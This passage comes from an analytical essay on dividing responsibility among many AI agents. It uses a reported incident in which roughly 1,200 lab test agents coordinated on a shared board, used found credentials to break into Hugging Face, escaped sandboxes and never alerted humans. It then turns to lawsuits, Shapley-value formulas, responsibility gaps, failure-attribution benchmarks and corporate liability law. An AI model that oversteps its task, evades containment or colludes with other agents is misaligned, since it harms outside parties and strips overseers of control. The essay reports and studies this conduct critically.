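That is nearly four motives per agent. Wijk and colleagues did not check the labels closely, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the low number for assignments is consistent with the other evidence. Most recruits seem to have read the board and joined without orders, which is more like a crowd with a few organizers than a chain of command.

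**Agents that ended their own runs.** The strongest evidence for a single collective agent is that some agents gave up their own tasks to help the others. Agents that had already seen a flag they had not earned called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but could teach the others something. Agent 53927 volunteered for a test that risked an irrecoverable crash, and its transcript ends right after the test. Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment, tried to delay it, and seems to have gone through with it after a peer argued that the result would "save hundreds".

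Worker ants make similar sacrifices for their colony, but the parallel is weaker than it looks. The poisoned agents believed they had almost nothing to lose. Agent 49903, which had invented one of the experiments, removed its own version minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

The agents also got in each other's way. They developed rules that let one agent veto a plan or tell others to hold. These often worked, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a high-stakes proposal before going ahead. On July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. Signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but only the name the holder had claimed tied a key to a particular instance.

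A test of collective agency might help here, but the causal test described earlier requires changing the members' goals and observing how the group responds. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an unreleased internal research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

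### Seven candidates for the responsible unit

| Candidate | Evidence in its favor | What holding it responsible would achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One instance, such as 38148c | It found the credentials and the first way in | Very little, because its run is over and other agents repeated its steps |
| PHASEONE10841 with its successor | Same task, shared notes, one continuing project | A reminder that ending a run does not end its project, though neither agent led the attack |
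| A workstream, such as the effort to understand the scorer | The attack grew out of it, and its members shared an aim | Attention to the false belief about the scorer that drove the attack |
| The roughly 700 attackers | They all took part in the harmful act | The closest match to the harm, but there is nobody left to punish and no money |
| The roughly 1,200 agents on the board | They shared the credentials, tools and notes that the attack used | A reason to close the whole channel, though about 500 of them did not attack |
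| All instances of the internal model | About 95% of the attackers, all with the same training | A reason to withdraw or retrain the model, though this misses the GPT-5.6 Sol agents |
| OpenAI | It launched the agents, ran the service they misused and had earlier warnings | Payment, court orders and changes to how it tests models |

The argument against holding a single instance responsible is close to the "someone else would have" excuse that Thompson rejected. Hundreds of nearly interchangeable agents were working on the same problem, so another agent would probably have taken almost any step that one of them took. OpenAI's technical report describes two instances of the internal model independently gaining the same access outside their sandboxes on the same day. Thompson's reply answers this excuse if the instances are separate agents.

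The grouping also determines how to judge the agents that had doubts. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were attacking, so "We should continue." At least one other concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. An agent using the name 38148C, apparently the one that had found the credentials, vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. If the 1,200 were separate agents, the one that stayed out did nothing wrong in this respect and the rest knowingly joined in. If they were one agent, the refusal was only a doubt that this agent overrode. None of the 1,200 told a human, and the investigators found only between three and six that considered it.

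The 1,200 agents that used the main board until July 13 are the best candidate if the test is persistence, because the board lasted longer than many of them. After July 13, a later set of agents rediscovered it and adopted the practice of signing messages. But this also makes 1,200 a strange place to draw the line, since July 13 is the last day OpenAI put in scope and a later cutoff would have given the same organization more members.

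The evidence for assigning responsibility to the model as a whole comes from its training. OpenAI's review of its records found that agents increasingly shared data with one another without permission over the course of a training run that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI believes this started because it trains some agents to work together, and the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. But the weights alone don't explain why these instances attacked and others did not, since tens of thousands of agents ran and only about 1,200 turned up on this board. OpenAI says the agents behind the incident were using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, and most had tasks that no model had solved.

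OpenAI's responsibility rests largely on what its staff knew before July 8. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report admitted that it missed and failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders repaired a service after an outage, but the leaders in charge did not understand what the communication between agents meant. The tests resumed on July 7. As in the strawberry case, one part of the organization had seen the warning and another part made the decision, but here the parts were made up of people instead of agents.

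### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

Wijk and colleagues worked under an agreement with OpenAI that limited them to seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether different model instances collaborated, and how
- whether the test itself contributed to the behavior

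Two of these questions group the agents, the first by counting models and the sixth by counting instances. None is about who was responsible. The agreement did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of safeguards, the company's investigation or its planned remedies. It also did not cover how the behavior arose in training, which someone would need to know to hold the model as a whole responsible.

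OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, but Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. They also say that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, though they stand by their substantive claims.

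The transcripts cover a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board in the main week. About 7% of them contain entries that agents had falsified, but only in small tests, as far as the investigators could see. Because there was so much material, the investigators had AI agents read most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were. This matters for anyone who wants to treat the swarm as one agent, because some of its apparent unity may come from the model's reading of the transcripts.

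### Who did it, according to whom

Accounts of the attack differ on whether the attacker was one agent or hundreds. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, blamed "an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose it was. Even after OpenAI came forward on July 21, Hugging Face's reconstruction, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarizes, described one agent and about 17,600 actions. An employee who worked on the reconstruction told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The attack looked like the work of a single intruder from inside Hugging Face because only OpenAI had the message board, which showed that hundreds of agents were involved.

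OpenAI's technical report says that two models were involved and that the internal one drove most of the activity. The company's blog post says that no human directed the agents' actions, and calls the agents a "complex and amorphous collective" that was not perfectly coherent. Wijk and colleagues mostly write about named agents, but they credit "the board" with results that no single agent could have reached.

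Press reports differ in how many agents they describe, as well as in what kind. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) refers to OpenAI's "AI agent". Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* refers to dozens of agents, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* refers to thousands that collaborated on the board. Some of these differences are errors. The singular is harder to dismiss as an error, because "its AI agent" could mean the model, the swarm or the first instance to get in.

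Officials also differ on who carried out the attack. A coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI in August attributed the breach to one experimental model, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed three months later, describes coordinated actions by "hundreds of individual autonomous AI agents" but calls the attack as a whole "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and says the attack was foreseeable.

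### The lawsuits went straight to the company

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. After it found out, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Parties other than Hugging Face filed the two lawsuits over the attack.

The first was from a public interest law nonprofit, LASST, which sued OpenAI in a California state court on September 29. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim, "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST argues that the company broke California law by failing to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit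 meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on November 16. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, in violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. It asks for an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the state's claims.

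Both suits cite the number of agents to show how serious the failure was, but neither depends on it to identify a defendant. The state's defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with 100 placeholders for parties it may name later.

The number of agents could matter again when a court sets the penalty. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The two defendants would together owe $5,000 if the whole attack were one violation, $3.5 million if each of the 700 agents' participation were one, and $88 million if each of the 17,600 recorded actions were one. A court might instead count misleading statements or affected parties, but if it counts intrusions, someone will have to decide what one intrusion is.

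### Whether the company's responsibility makes the grouping irrelevant

I think California's approach settles who should be liable for compensation and penalties in this case, apart from the counting problem above. Every candidate in the table above, from one instance to all instances of the model, is part of OpenAI. The company chose the tests, set the budgets, switched off some of the safeguards and decided to resume after the July outage. It is also the only candidate that can pay anybody or obey a court order. If the law treated the swarm as the wrongdoer, OpenAI would have an excuse and Hugging Face would gain nothing.

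However, this settles the question because one company ran all the agents. In the strawberry case, the forecaster belonged to another firm, so it mattered whether the forecaster was part of the team. If a second developer's agents had found the board and supplied the credentials, a court would have had to decide which acts belonged together before it could divide the damages between the two companies.

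How agents are grouped matters for prevention even when one company runs them all. On July 5, responders found a compromised service, repaired it, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could do with it. The repair also wiped the agents' message board. These were sensible steps against individual agents exploiting a weakness, but they did not change whatever the model had learned. The agents that OpenAI launched next included instances of a model it had trained while the earlier board was in use, and a day after the tests resumed they had built a new one. Staff who saw the problem as a collective, or as a trait of the model, would have had more reason to keep the tests paused, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

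After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights, started building more isolated sandboxes, and invested in monitoring agents' reasoning. Axios quotes Cotra calling a focus on securing the test environments alone a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motivations will look for new holes. There is already some evidence that she may be right. California alleges that on September 20, after the security improvements, an agent from an unidentified internal model escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

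It is harder to say whether removing the coordinators would have worked. Activity on the board fell sharply after JAN183411 and the other coordinators stopped on July 12, but many ordinary members stopped at the same moment, and the attack had so far turned up nothing useful about the scorer. Any of the three could explain the drop, so it doesn't show that the swarm depended on its coordinators. An investigator would want to know which it was, because stopping a few coordinators is much easier than stopping everyone.

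An engineer can close the channel between agents, retrain the model and give agents a way to report an impossible task without deciding which of the seven candidates was the attacker. A sanction does require a choice, because a court that orders OpenAI to withdraw the responsible agent has to specify whether it means the 700 runs, which are over, or the model, which OpenAI could run again.

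## Dividing responsibility by formula when the number of agents is in doubt

A court or auditor could give each agent a share of the responsibility instead of choosing one wrongdoer. The usual formula for this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players. It can also divide a harm, but the shares depend on which agents are counted as players.

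### How the Shapley value works

An agent's Shapley value is the average increase in the probability of the harm when that agent joins the activity, taken over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

Suppose the planner P, drafter D and checker C from the earlier example all make a mistake, and a bad report goes out. The report would have been fine if any one of them had done its job, so the harm occurs only when the last agent joins. Each agent is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 2/6, or 1/3, of the responsibility.

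In symbols, with n agents and v(J) for the probability of harm that the set J brings about:

share of i = Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J that leaves out agent i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of J come before i, and the second is what i adds when it joins them.

In many real cases it is unclear what v(J) should be, because it depends on what the agents outside J do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) assumes that the outsiders do whatever makes the harm least likely. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop 20% of the time and car 2 would have failed 60% of the time.

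| Cars that behave as they actually did | What the other car does | Probability of a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | | 1 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| Neither | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Car 1 adds 0.48 if it joins first (0.6 − 0.12) and 0.8 if it joins second (1 − 0.2), for an average of 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.08 or 0.4, for an average of 0.24. Car 1 gets the larger share because its brakes were better, so it gave up a better chance of preventing the crash. The shares add up to 0.88 because there was a 12% risk that neither car could have removed.

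Mu and Najib prove three fairness properties. The shares add up to the avoidable part of the harm, two agents that contribute identically get equal shares, and an agent that contributes nothing gets zero. They do not claim that the result measures moral responsibility.

They also claim that an agent's share cannot fall when the outcome is defined more broadly, provided that the broader outcome was avoidable. This seems to be false. Suppose P and D each leak a file. P's share for the outcome "P leaked" is 1, but for the broader outcome "somebody leaked", either leak was enough, so P and D get 1/2 each. The proof assumes that a higher v for every set means a higher share for every agent, but shares depend on the differences in v between sets. Their additivity results, which relate an agent's share for "either outcome" to its shares for each, rest on a reversed inequality and also have counterexamples.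 The three fairness properties do not depend on these claims, but a lawyer could change an agent's share by redescribing the harm, even with the list of agents fixed.

### What happens when the count changes

If D and C are one agent, there are only two players, and P's share of responsibility for the bad report rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although P did nothing differently.

The same thing happens in the strawberry case. If a correct forecast, a forwarded warning or a refused order would each have prevented the $150,000 loss, the forecaster, the orchestrator and the ordering copy each get 1/3 of the responsibility, and the other two copies get none. The forecasting company would then owe $50,000. If the wholesaler's instances count as one agent, it would owe $75,000. So the wholesaler would argue that its instances are one agent, and the forecasting company would argue they are several.

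Their positions reverse for a different kind of harm, where the wholesaler would prefer its copies to count as two agents. Suppose a bad payment goes out whenever at least two of three agents approve it. Two of the agents are the wholesaler's copies, the third is the outside company's, and all three approve. If the copies count as two agents, all three agents have a 1/3 share of the responsibility, so the wholesaler is responsible for 2/3. If they count as one agent with two votes, that agent could have made the payment alone, so the wholesaler is responsible for all of it and the outside company for none.

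When a harm needs every agent and the agents are otherwise interchangeable, a formula that treats them equally and divides the whole harm among them must give each one a share of 1/n. Any formula that has these two fairness properties and uses only the list of agents will therefore change P's share when the number of agents listed changes, so switching to another such formula doesn't solve the problem.

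### Giving the formula a grouping

The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a version in 1977 that takes a grouping as a second input. It averages only over the orders in which the members of a group join consecutively. If D and C form a group, the remaining orders are PDC, PCD, DCP and CDP. P is last in two of them, and D and C are last in one each, so the Owen value is 1/2 for P and 1/4 each for D and C.

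This gives some protection against splitting. P's share of the bad report stays at 1/2 however many copies the operator of D and C starts, because the copies enter as a block. Splitting still changes the shares within the block, though. If D becomes two agents, the block's three members get 1/6 each, so C's share falls from 1/4 to 1/6 and the two agents that replace D together carry 1/3.

The larger problem is that the Owen value needs someone to choose the grouping. These are the results for the bad report under each way of grouping the three agents:

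| Grouping | P | D | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All separate, or all in one group | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D with C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| P with D | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| P with C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The information measure produced an exact tie between the last two rows. The planner's share is the same in both, but the drafter and the checker swap places, and either could double its rival's share by winning the argument about grouping. The Owen value also requires a partition, so it cannot accept both pairs at once when P belongs to each. (A court could average the rows, which brings problems of its own.)

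Another defense is to weight agents instead of treating them equally, and to require an agent's copies to divide its weight between them. When a harm requires every agent's participation, weighted versions of the Shapley value divide the blame in proportion to the weights, so copying no longer changes anyone else's share. But someone still has to decide whether D and C are copies of one agent or two agents with full weight, which is the original question.

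The most practical defense is probably to define the groups by something that exists before the harm and is hard to change, such as the account that pays for the agents or a contract between the companies. In the strawberry case, this would put all the wholesaler's instances in one group and set the forecasting company's share at $75,000. That figure would be predictable and hard to manipulate, but it would not establish how many agents there were.

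### Outcomes for which no member is responsible

The Shapley value always assigns someone a share of the responsibility for an avoidable harm, but other tests can find no one responsible. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees study these responsibility voids, in which a group brings about an outcome for which no member is responsible. One of their results, as summarized in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), applies when members vote on several criteria and the votes are then combined, as in List's court. A procedure of this kind with no voids must either be a dictatorship or fragment responsibility, so that different members are responsible for different aspects of the outcome.

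The theorem takes the list of members as given. If three copies vote as separate agents, their operator has to accept voids, fragmentation or a copy that decides alone. If the three copies are one agent, that agent decides alone and there is no void.

Under Jiang and Naumov's strict test, an agent is responsible for a harm only if it had an action that would have prevented the harm no matter what the others did. Suppose two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river, and both dump it at the same time. Neither factory could have guaranteed the fish's survival, so neither is responsible.

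Much of this gap exists because the test is strict. Thompson's version of causation would count both factories as causes, because each one's act would have been necessary if the other had held back. Mu and Najib's formula gives them 1/2 each. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, adapt Braham and van Hees's idea of contributive responsibility, which roughly means belonging to a coalition that brings the outcome about. Both factories meet that description too. Still, the strict test matches a common excuse ("nothing I did would have made a difference"), so it is worth knowing what can be built on it.

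The responsibility gap narrows if the factories decide in sequence. If factory A decides first and B sees the result, B is responsible whenever A holds back and B dumps. The gap remains only when A dumps, and A is responsible for that gap because it could have held back, which would have made B answerable for any harm. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls this second-order responsibility. Similarly, when nobody reviews a conference paper, the assigned reviewer is responsible. If the organizers assigned no one, the program chair is responsible for the fact that no one is responsible.

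The second order can also have a gap, and the next step is then to look for responsibility at the third. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents decide one after another and each acts once, some agent is responsible at the nth order or earlier.

The theorem still holds when two agents that act consecutively are merged, since the result is just a shorter sequence, but a different agent is then responsible. Suppose three factories have 20 kg each, and A holds back before B and C dump. If the factories count as three agents, B is second-order responsible, and C is not responsible at all because the fish were already doomed when it acted. If B and C count as one agent, that agent is responsible in the ordinary, first-order sense because it could have held back.

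Merging A and C is worse because the merged agent acts both before and after B, so the theorem no longer applies. Jiang and Naumov cite an earlier result by Shi that allows agents to act repeatedly, but for n yes-or-no choices it guarantees an answer only by order 2ⁿ − 1. With ten choices, this means order 1,023 instead of 10. An orchestrator that delegates, reads replies and delegates again is acting repeatedly, so only the weaker guarantee applies to many AI organizations. Neither result covers agents that act at the same time, as hundreds did in the attack on Hugging Face.

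The work on sequential decisions also covers the opposite problem, diffusion, in which several agents are responsible at once and each can blame the others. For example, Ann, Bob and Charles each choose a costume for a dance competition, and Ann has to match at least one of the men. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible for a mismatch. If she chooses first, Bob and Charles are both responsible, because either could have matched her.

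If a state grants a prisoner clemency only when a board and the governor both support it, and both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone. This is true whoever goes first, so no ordering of the two helps divide responsibility.

The diffusion disappears if Bob and Charles count as one agent, and the gap disappears if the board and the governor do. Merging agents can also create diffusion. Suppose a payment goes out if a paying agent sends it and at least one of two reviewers has approved it. Both reviewers approve a bad payment, and the paying agent sends it. Only the paying agent could have stopped it alone. If the two reviewers count as one agent, that agent could also have stopped it alone, so two agents are responsible instead of one. Merging can close a gap but cannot open one, because a merged agent can do anything its members could do. A company that wanted gaps would therefore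 want its agents counted as finely as possible.

Jiang and Naumov's main results are about how hard these properties are to check. Deciding whether a procedure is free of gaps is harder than the problems computer scientists consider intractable, and it gets harder with each order of responsibility. An auditor unsure of the grouping would have to repeat the check for each candidate grouping. But for organizations with only a few yes-or-no decisions, a computer could try every case.

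### Automated attempts to find the agent at fault

Developers also assign blame, usually to find out what to fix, and since 2025 researchers have tested whether AI can do it for them. The first benchmark was Who&When, which *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes as a set of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. In the original Who&When experiments, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

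The figure for agents is less impressive than it looks because each case has few agents to choose from. According to *POIROT* (2026), a subset of 121 cases has 23 with two agents, 89 with three and 9 with four, and exactly one agent is at fault in each case. Guessing at random would be right about 36% of the time. If two agents in every three- and four-agent case were counted as one, guessing would be right about 49% of the time. A score for naming the agent at fault therefore means little unless we know how finely the benchmark divides a system into agents.

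Later benchmarks are much larger. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failed runs. Its developers replay part of a successful run exactly and then inject an error, and according to *ReCast* (2026) they keep only the cases where the error turns success into failure. This gives much better evidence of cause than an expert reading a log afterward. *AgenTracer* uses replay and injected faults to train a small model, which beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *AgenTracer* also reports that the accuracy of reasoning models at the time was generally below 10%.

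The newest results seem to show rapid progress, at least on injected errors:

| Benchmark | Failures | Method | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When | Natural, labeled by experts | Best original result | Agent 53.5%, step 14.2% |
| *Who&When Pro*, text runs | 6,257 injected | RecordRoute | Step 90.86% |
| TraceElephant | 218 natural | RecordRoute | Step 27.06% |
| AFTraj | 108 injected, 55 natural | GPT-4.1 | Step 50.3% |
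| Aegis | 600 conversations | GPT-4.1 | Exact set of faulty agents 20.7% |

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of the same name that compares the words and character strings in the records of a failed run and learns to rank the faulty record highest. It gets the agent, step and type of error all correct in 77.47% of the injected failures. The natural failures are harder to diagnose because each run has about 27 candidate steps instead of 6, and there are far fewer examples to train on.

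A second, more worrying reason is that a classifier can sometimes find the faulty step without checking it against the rest of the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that looks at one step at a time. In one of the systems in *Who&When Pro*, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. The injected errors evidently contain recognizable wording. In that system, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error in 310 of the 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels scored nearly 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning.

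The same pattern shows up on AFTraj, where a word-based classifier ties with GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier gets 65.7% of the injected failures right and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 gets 48.1% and 54.5%. Differences in the tasks may explain part of this, since all the coding failures are injected. But an investigator of a real accident is dealing with a natural failure, so I would trust the results on natural failures.

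Better records help up to a point. TelemetrySuffBench reports that full execution traces improved attribution on TraceElephant by up to 76.5%. But in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts received the complete traces of 289 runs, and of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause of failure, only 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by just one. Some of this disagreement could be carelessness, though the study screened the experts with interviews and test cases. The paper argues that experts differ over what a correct run would have looked like, for instance whether the agents should have searched the web before writing code. There can then be several valid answers, in which the failure is attributed to different agents.

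Even this benchmark assumes that the agents are known. The definition by In and colleagues has a fixed list of agents, with exactly one acting at each step. Duan and colleagues also start from a given set of agents, and RecordRoute identifies the responsible agent by reading the name attached to the record it selected. If the label is "drafter" and a method answers "planner", the answer is right only if both names refer to the same agent. None of these benchmarks would detect that the number of agents was in doubt.

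The step does not have this problem, because a message that misread a unit is the same message however one groups the agents. The step is therefore the more useful output for an organization with disputed boundaries, but it is harder to identify with these methods. *ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids the labels by crediting a diagnosis if the change it recommends works when the run is replayed, whether or not it found the earliest cause. That standard is sensible for repairs but would be less useful for dividing the $150,000, since a correct forecast, a forwarded warning and a refused order would all pass, and those changes would not all fall to the same company.

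## How courts decide which company in a corporate group answers for a harm

Company law uses registration to define the responsible unit before anything goes wrong. A registered company is a legal person with its own property, contracts and debts, and anyone can look it up. But one business can consist of many companies that own one another, and a court then has to decide which of them pays for a harm. Judges have worked on this problem for about a century.

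For example, the European Court of Justice described the structure of the chemicals group Akzo Nobel in *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009). The company at the top owned all of Akzo Nobel Nederland, which owned all of Akzo Nobel Chemicals, which owned all of Akzo Nobel Functional Chemicals. A customer whom the group overcharged could blame the company that sent the invoice, any company above it, or the whole group. These candidates are nested, like the two copies and the larger team in the strawberry case, but nobody doubts how many companies there are.

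By default, each company answers only for its own acts and debts. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only the money they put in. A parent company controls a subsidiary by owning its shares, so it gets the same protection as an individual shareholder. Defenders of the rule usually argue that large undertakings could not raise capital without it. But it also lets a business put its riskiest activities into companies with almost no assets.

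### A taxi fleet split into ten companies

A taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. The cab belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company had two cabs and apparently carried only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the state required. Walkovszky said the ten companies shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garaging, and so were really one business. He sued all ten companies and Carlton personally.

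The New York Court of Appeals, in *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), dismissed the claim against Carlton by five votes to two, although it let Walkovszky file a better complaint. The majority separated two claims that his complaint had run together:

- Enterprise liability: the company is a fragment of a larger combine of companies that actually conducts the business. The whole combine then pays, which here would mean all ten companies.
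- Piercing the corporate veil to reach the owner: the company is a dummy for a person who is really carrying on the business for himself. The owner then pays out of his own pocket.

Walkovszky's complaint described companies run as a single business, but he sought to hold their owner, Carlton, personally liable. For that, he needed specific allegations that Carlton and his associates were doing business as individuals, for instance by moving personal funds in and out of the companies whenever it suited them. Alleging that Carlton had "organized, managed, dominated and controlled" the fleet was not enough. Nor was it enough that the companies had few assets, because thousands of drivers who owned a single cab through a company were in the same position. The majority thought the legislature should raise the required insurance if it was too low.

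The majority's example of enterprise liability was an earlier taxi case, *Mangan v Terminal Transportation System Inc*. Four cab companies put the name "Terminal" and the same winged shield on their cabs. The firm behind the name serviced, inspected, repaired and dispatched the cabs. It held no shares in the companies, but it had mostly the same owners, and the court held it liable.

Victims can go unpaid even when a court holds the right companies liable, and enterprise liability might not have helped Walkovszky much. According to the dissent, the companies owned only their cabs, which were apparently mortgaged, and valuable city permits that creditors could not seize.

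Judge Keating, dissenting, thought a shareholder who takes part in running such a business should be personally liable if its capital cannot meet the liabilities that are certain to arise in the ordinary course of its work. He made exceptions for businesses that could not afford more insurance or that later ran into financial trouble.

The majority replied that Walkovszky's injuries were the same whether the cab belonged to a fleet or to a lone driver. That is true, but the better comparison is with one company that owned all 20 cabs. Walkovszky could then have made a claim against the other 18 cabs without proving anything about how the fleet operated. Enterprise liability puts a victim in that position, which cancels the advantage of splitting the business. Piercing the veil goes further because it reaches the shareholders, who would normally have been protected even if a single company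 had owned all 20 cabs.

### When the parent did the harmful thing itself

A court can sometimes avoid the boundary question by asking who carried out the harmful activity. The US Supreme Court did this in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998, reproduced on FindLaw). In 1965 CPC, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary to buy a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. The plant had already polluted the ground, and it continued to do so. After CPC sold the subsidiary and the buyer went bankrupt, officials found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste. The cleanup would cost tens of millions of dollars, and the subsidiary no longer existed. Under a federal statute, the government could recover the money from anyone who had owned or operated the plant.

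The Court said CPC could be liable derivatively, for what its subsidiary did, or directly, for what it did itself. Derivative liability requires piercing the corporate veil, usually because someone misused the subsidiary for a purpose such as fraud. The trial court had confused the two kinds of liability by asking how far CPC controlled its subsidiary. The Supreme Court held that direct liability depended on whether CPC operated the plant, and in particular whether it managed the waste or decisions about complying with environmental rules.

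A parent company can be directly liable without grounds for piercing the veil, and the reverse is also possible. The Court quoted an example of a parent that observes every formality and gives its subsidiary enough capital, but supervises the disposal of hazardous waste every day. That parent is liable as an operator, although a court would have no reason to pierce the veil. A parent that fills the subsidiary's board with its own people but leaves the waste to the plant's managers is not directly liable.

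Several people held posts at both companies, and the trial court had treated everything they did as CPC's act. The Supreme Court applied the usual presumption that such people "change hats" and represent the subsidiary when they act for it. The presumption weakens as the conduct departs from normal corporate behavior, and it is weakest when an officer acts against the subsidiary's interests and to the parent's advantage. It could not apply to G.R.D. Williams, who worked only for CPC but had issued directives on how the subsidiary should respond to regulators. The Court thought this might be enough to make CPC an operator and sent the case back for closer examination of his role.

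English judges reached a similar position through ordinary negligence law. In *Vedanta v Lungowe*, 1,826 residents of the Zambian city of Chingola sued the Zambian company that ran a copper mine and its British parent, Vedanta, claiming that toxic discharges from the mine had harmed them (JHA, *Vedanta Resources Plc & Anor v Lungowe & Ors*, 2019). The UK Supreme Court decided only that the case could go to trial in England, but it rejected Vedanta's argument that the claim would stretch negligence into new territory. According to Freshfields' *Lungowe v Vedanta*, the judges saw no need for a special rule because the usual negligence tests also cover parent companies.

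The question for trial was whether Vedanta had intervened enough in running the mine to owe the residents its own duty of care. RPC's *Duty of care can exist between parent company and third parties* distinguishes this from vicarious liability, in which one party answers for another's wrong. A parent can also take on the duty by telling the public that it supervises its subsidiaries. According to the law firm Ashurst, the evidence included a sustainability report in which Vedanta described its group-wide standards, training and monitoring. The case settled in 2021, so no court decided whether Vedanta had breached a duty. In a later case against Shell, the Supreme Court stressed that a parent's duty is never automatic and depends on the detailed facts.

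A drawback of this approach is that a parent can lower its risk of liability by supervising less, or by saying less about its supervision. A developer deciding whether to monitor its customers' agents would face the same incentive. The advantage is that nobody has to decide where one unit ends and another begins. In the strawberry case, if an engineer at the wholesaler had told the forecaster how to read the units, the misreading would be partly the wholesaler's own act, whether or not the forecaster belonged to its team.

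### The economic unit in EU competition law

European judges are much more willing to treat a group of companies as one wrongdoer. The EU's ban on cartels applies to "undertakings", which the Court of Justice defines as economic units that may consist of several legal persons. In the Akzo Nobel case, a lower court described such a unit as an organization of people and assets that pursues a specific economic aim over the long term.

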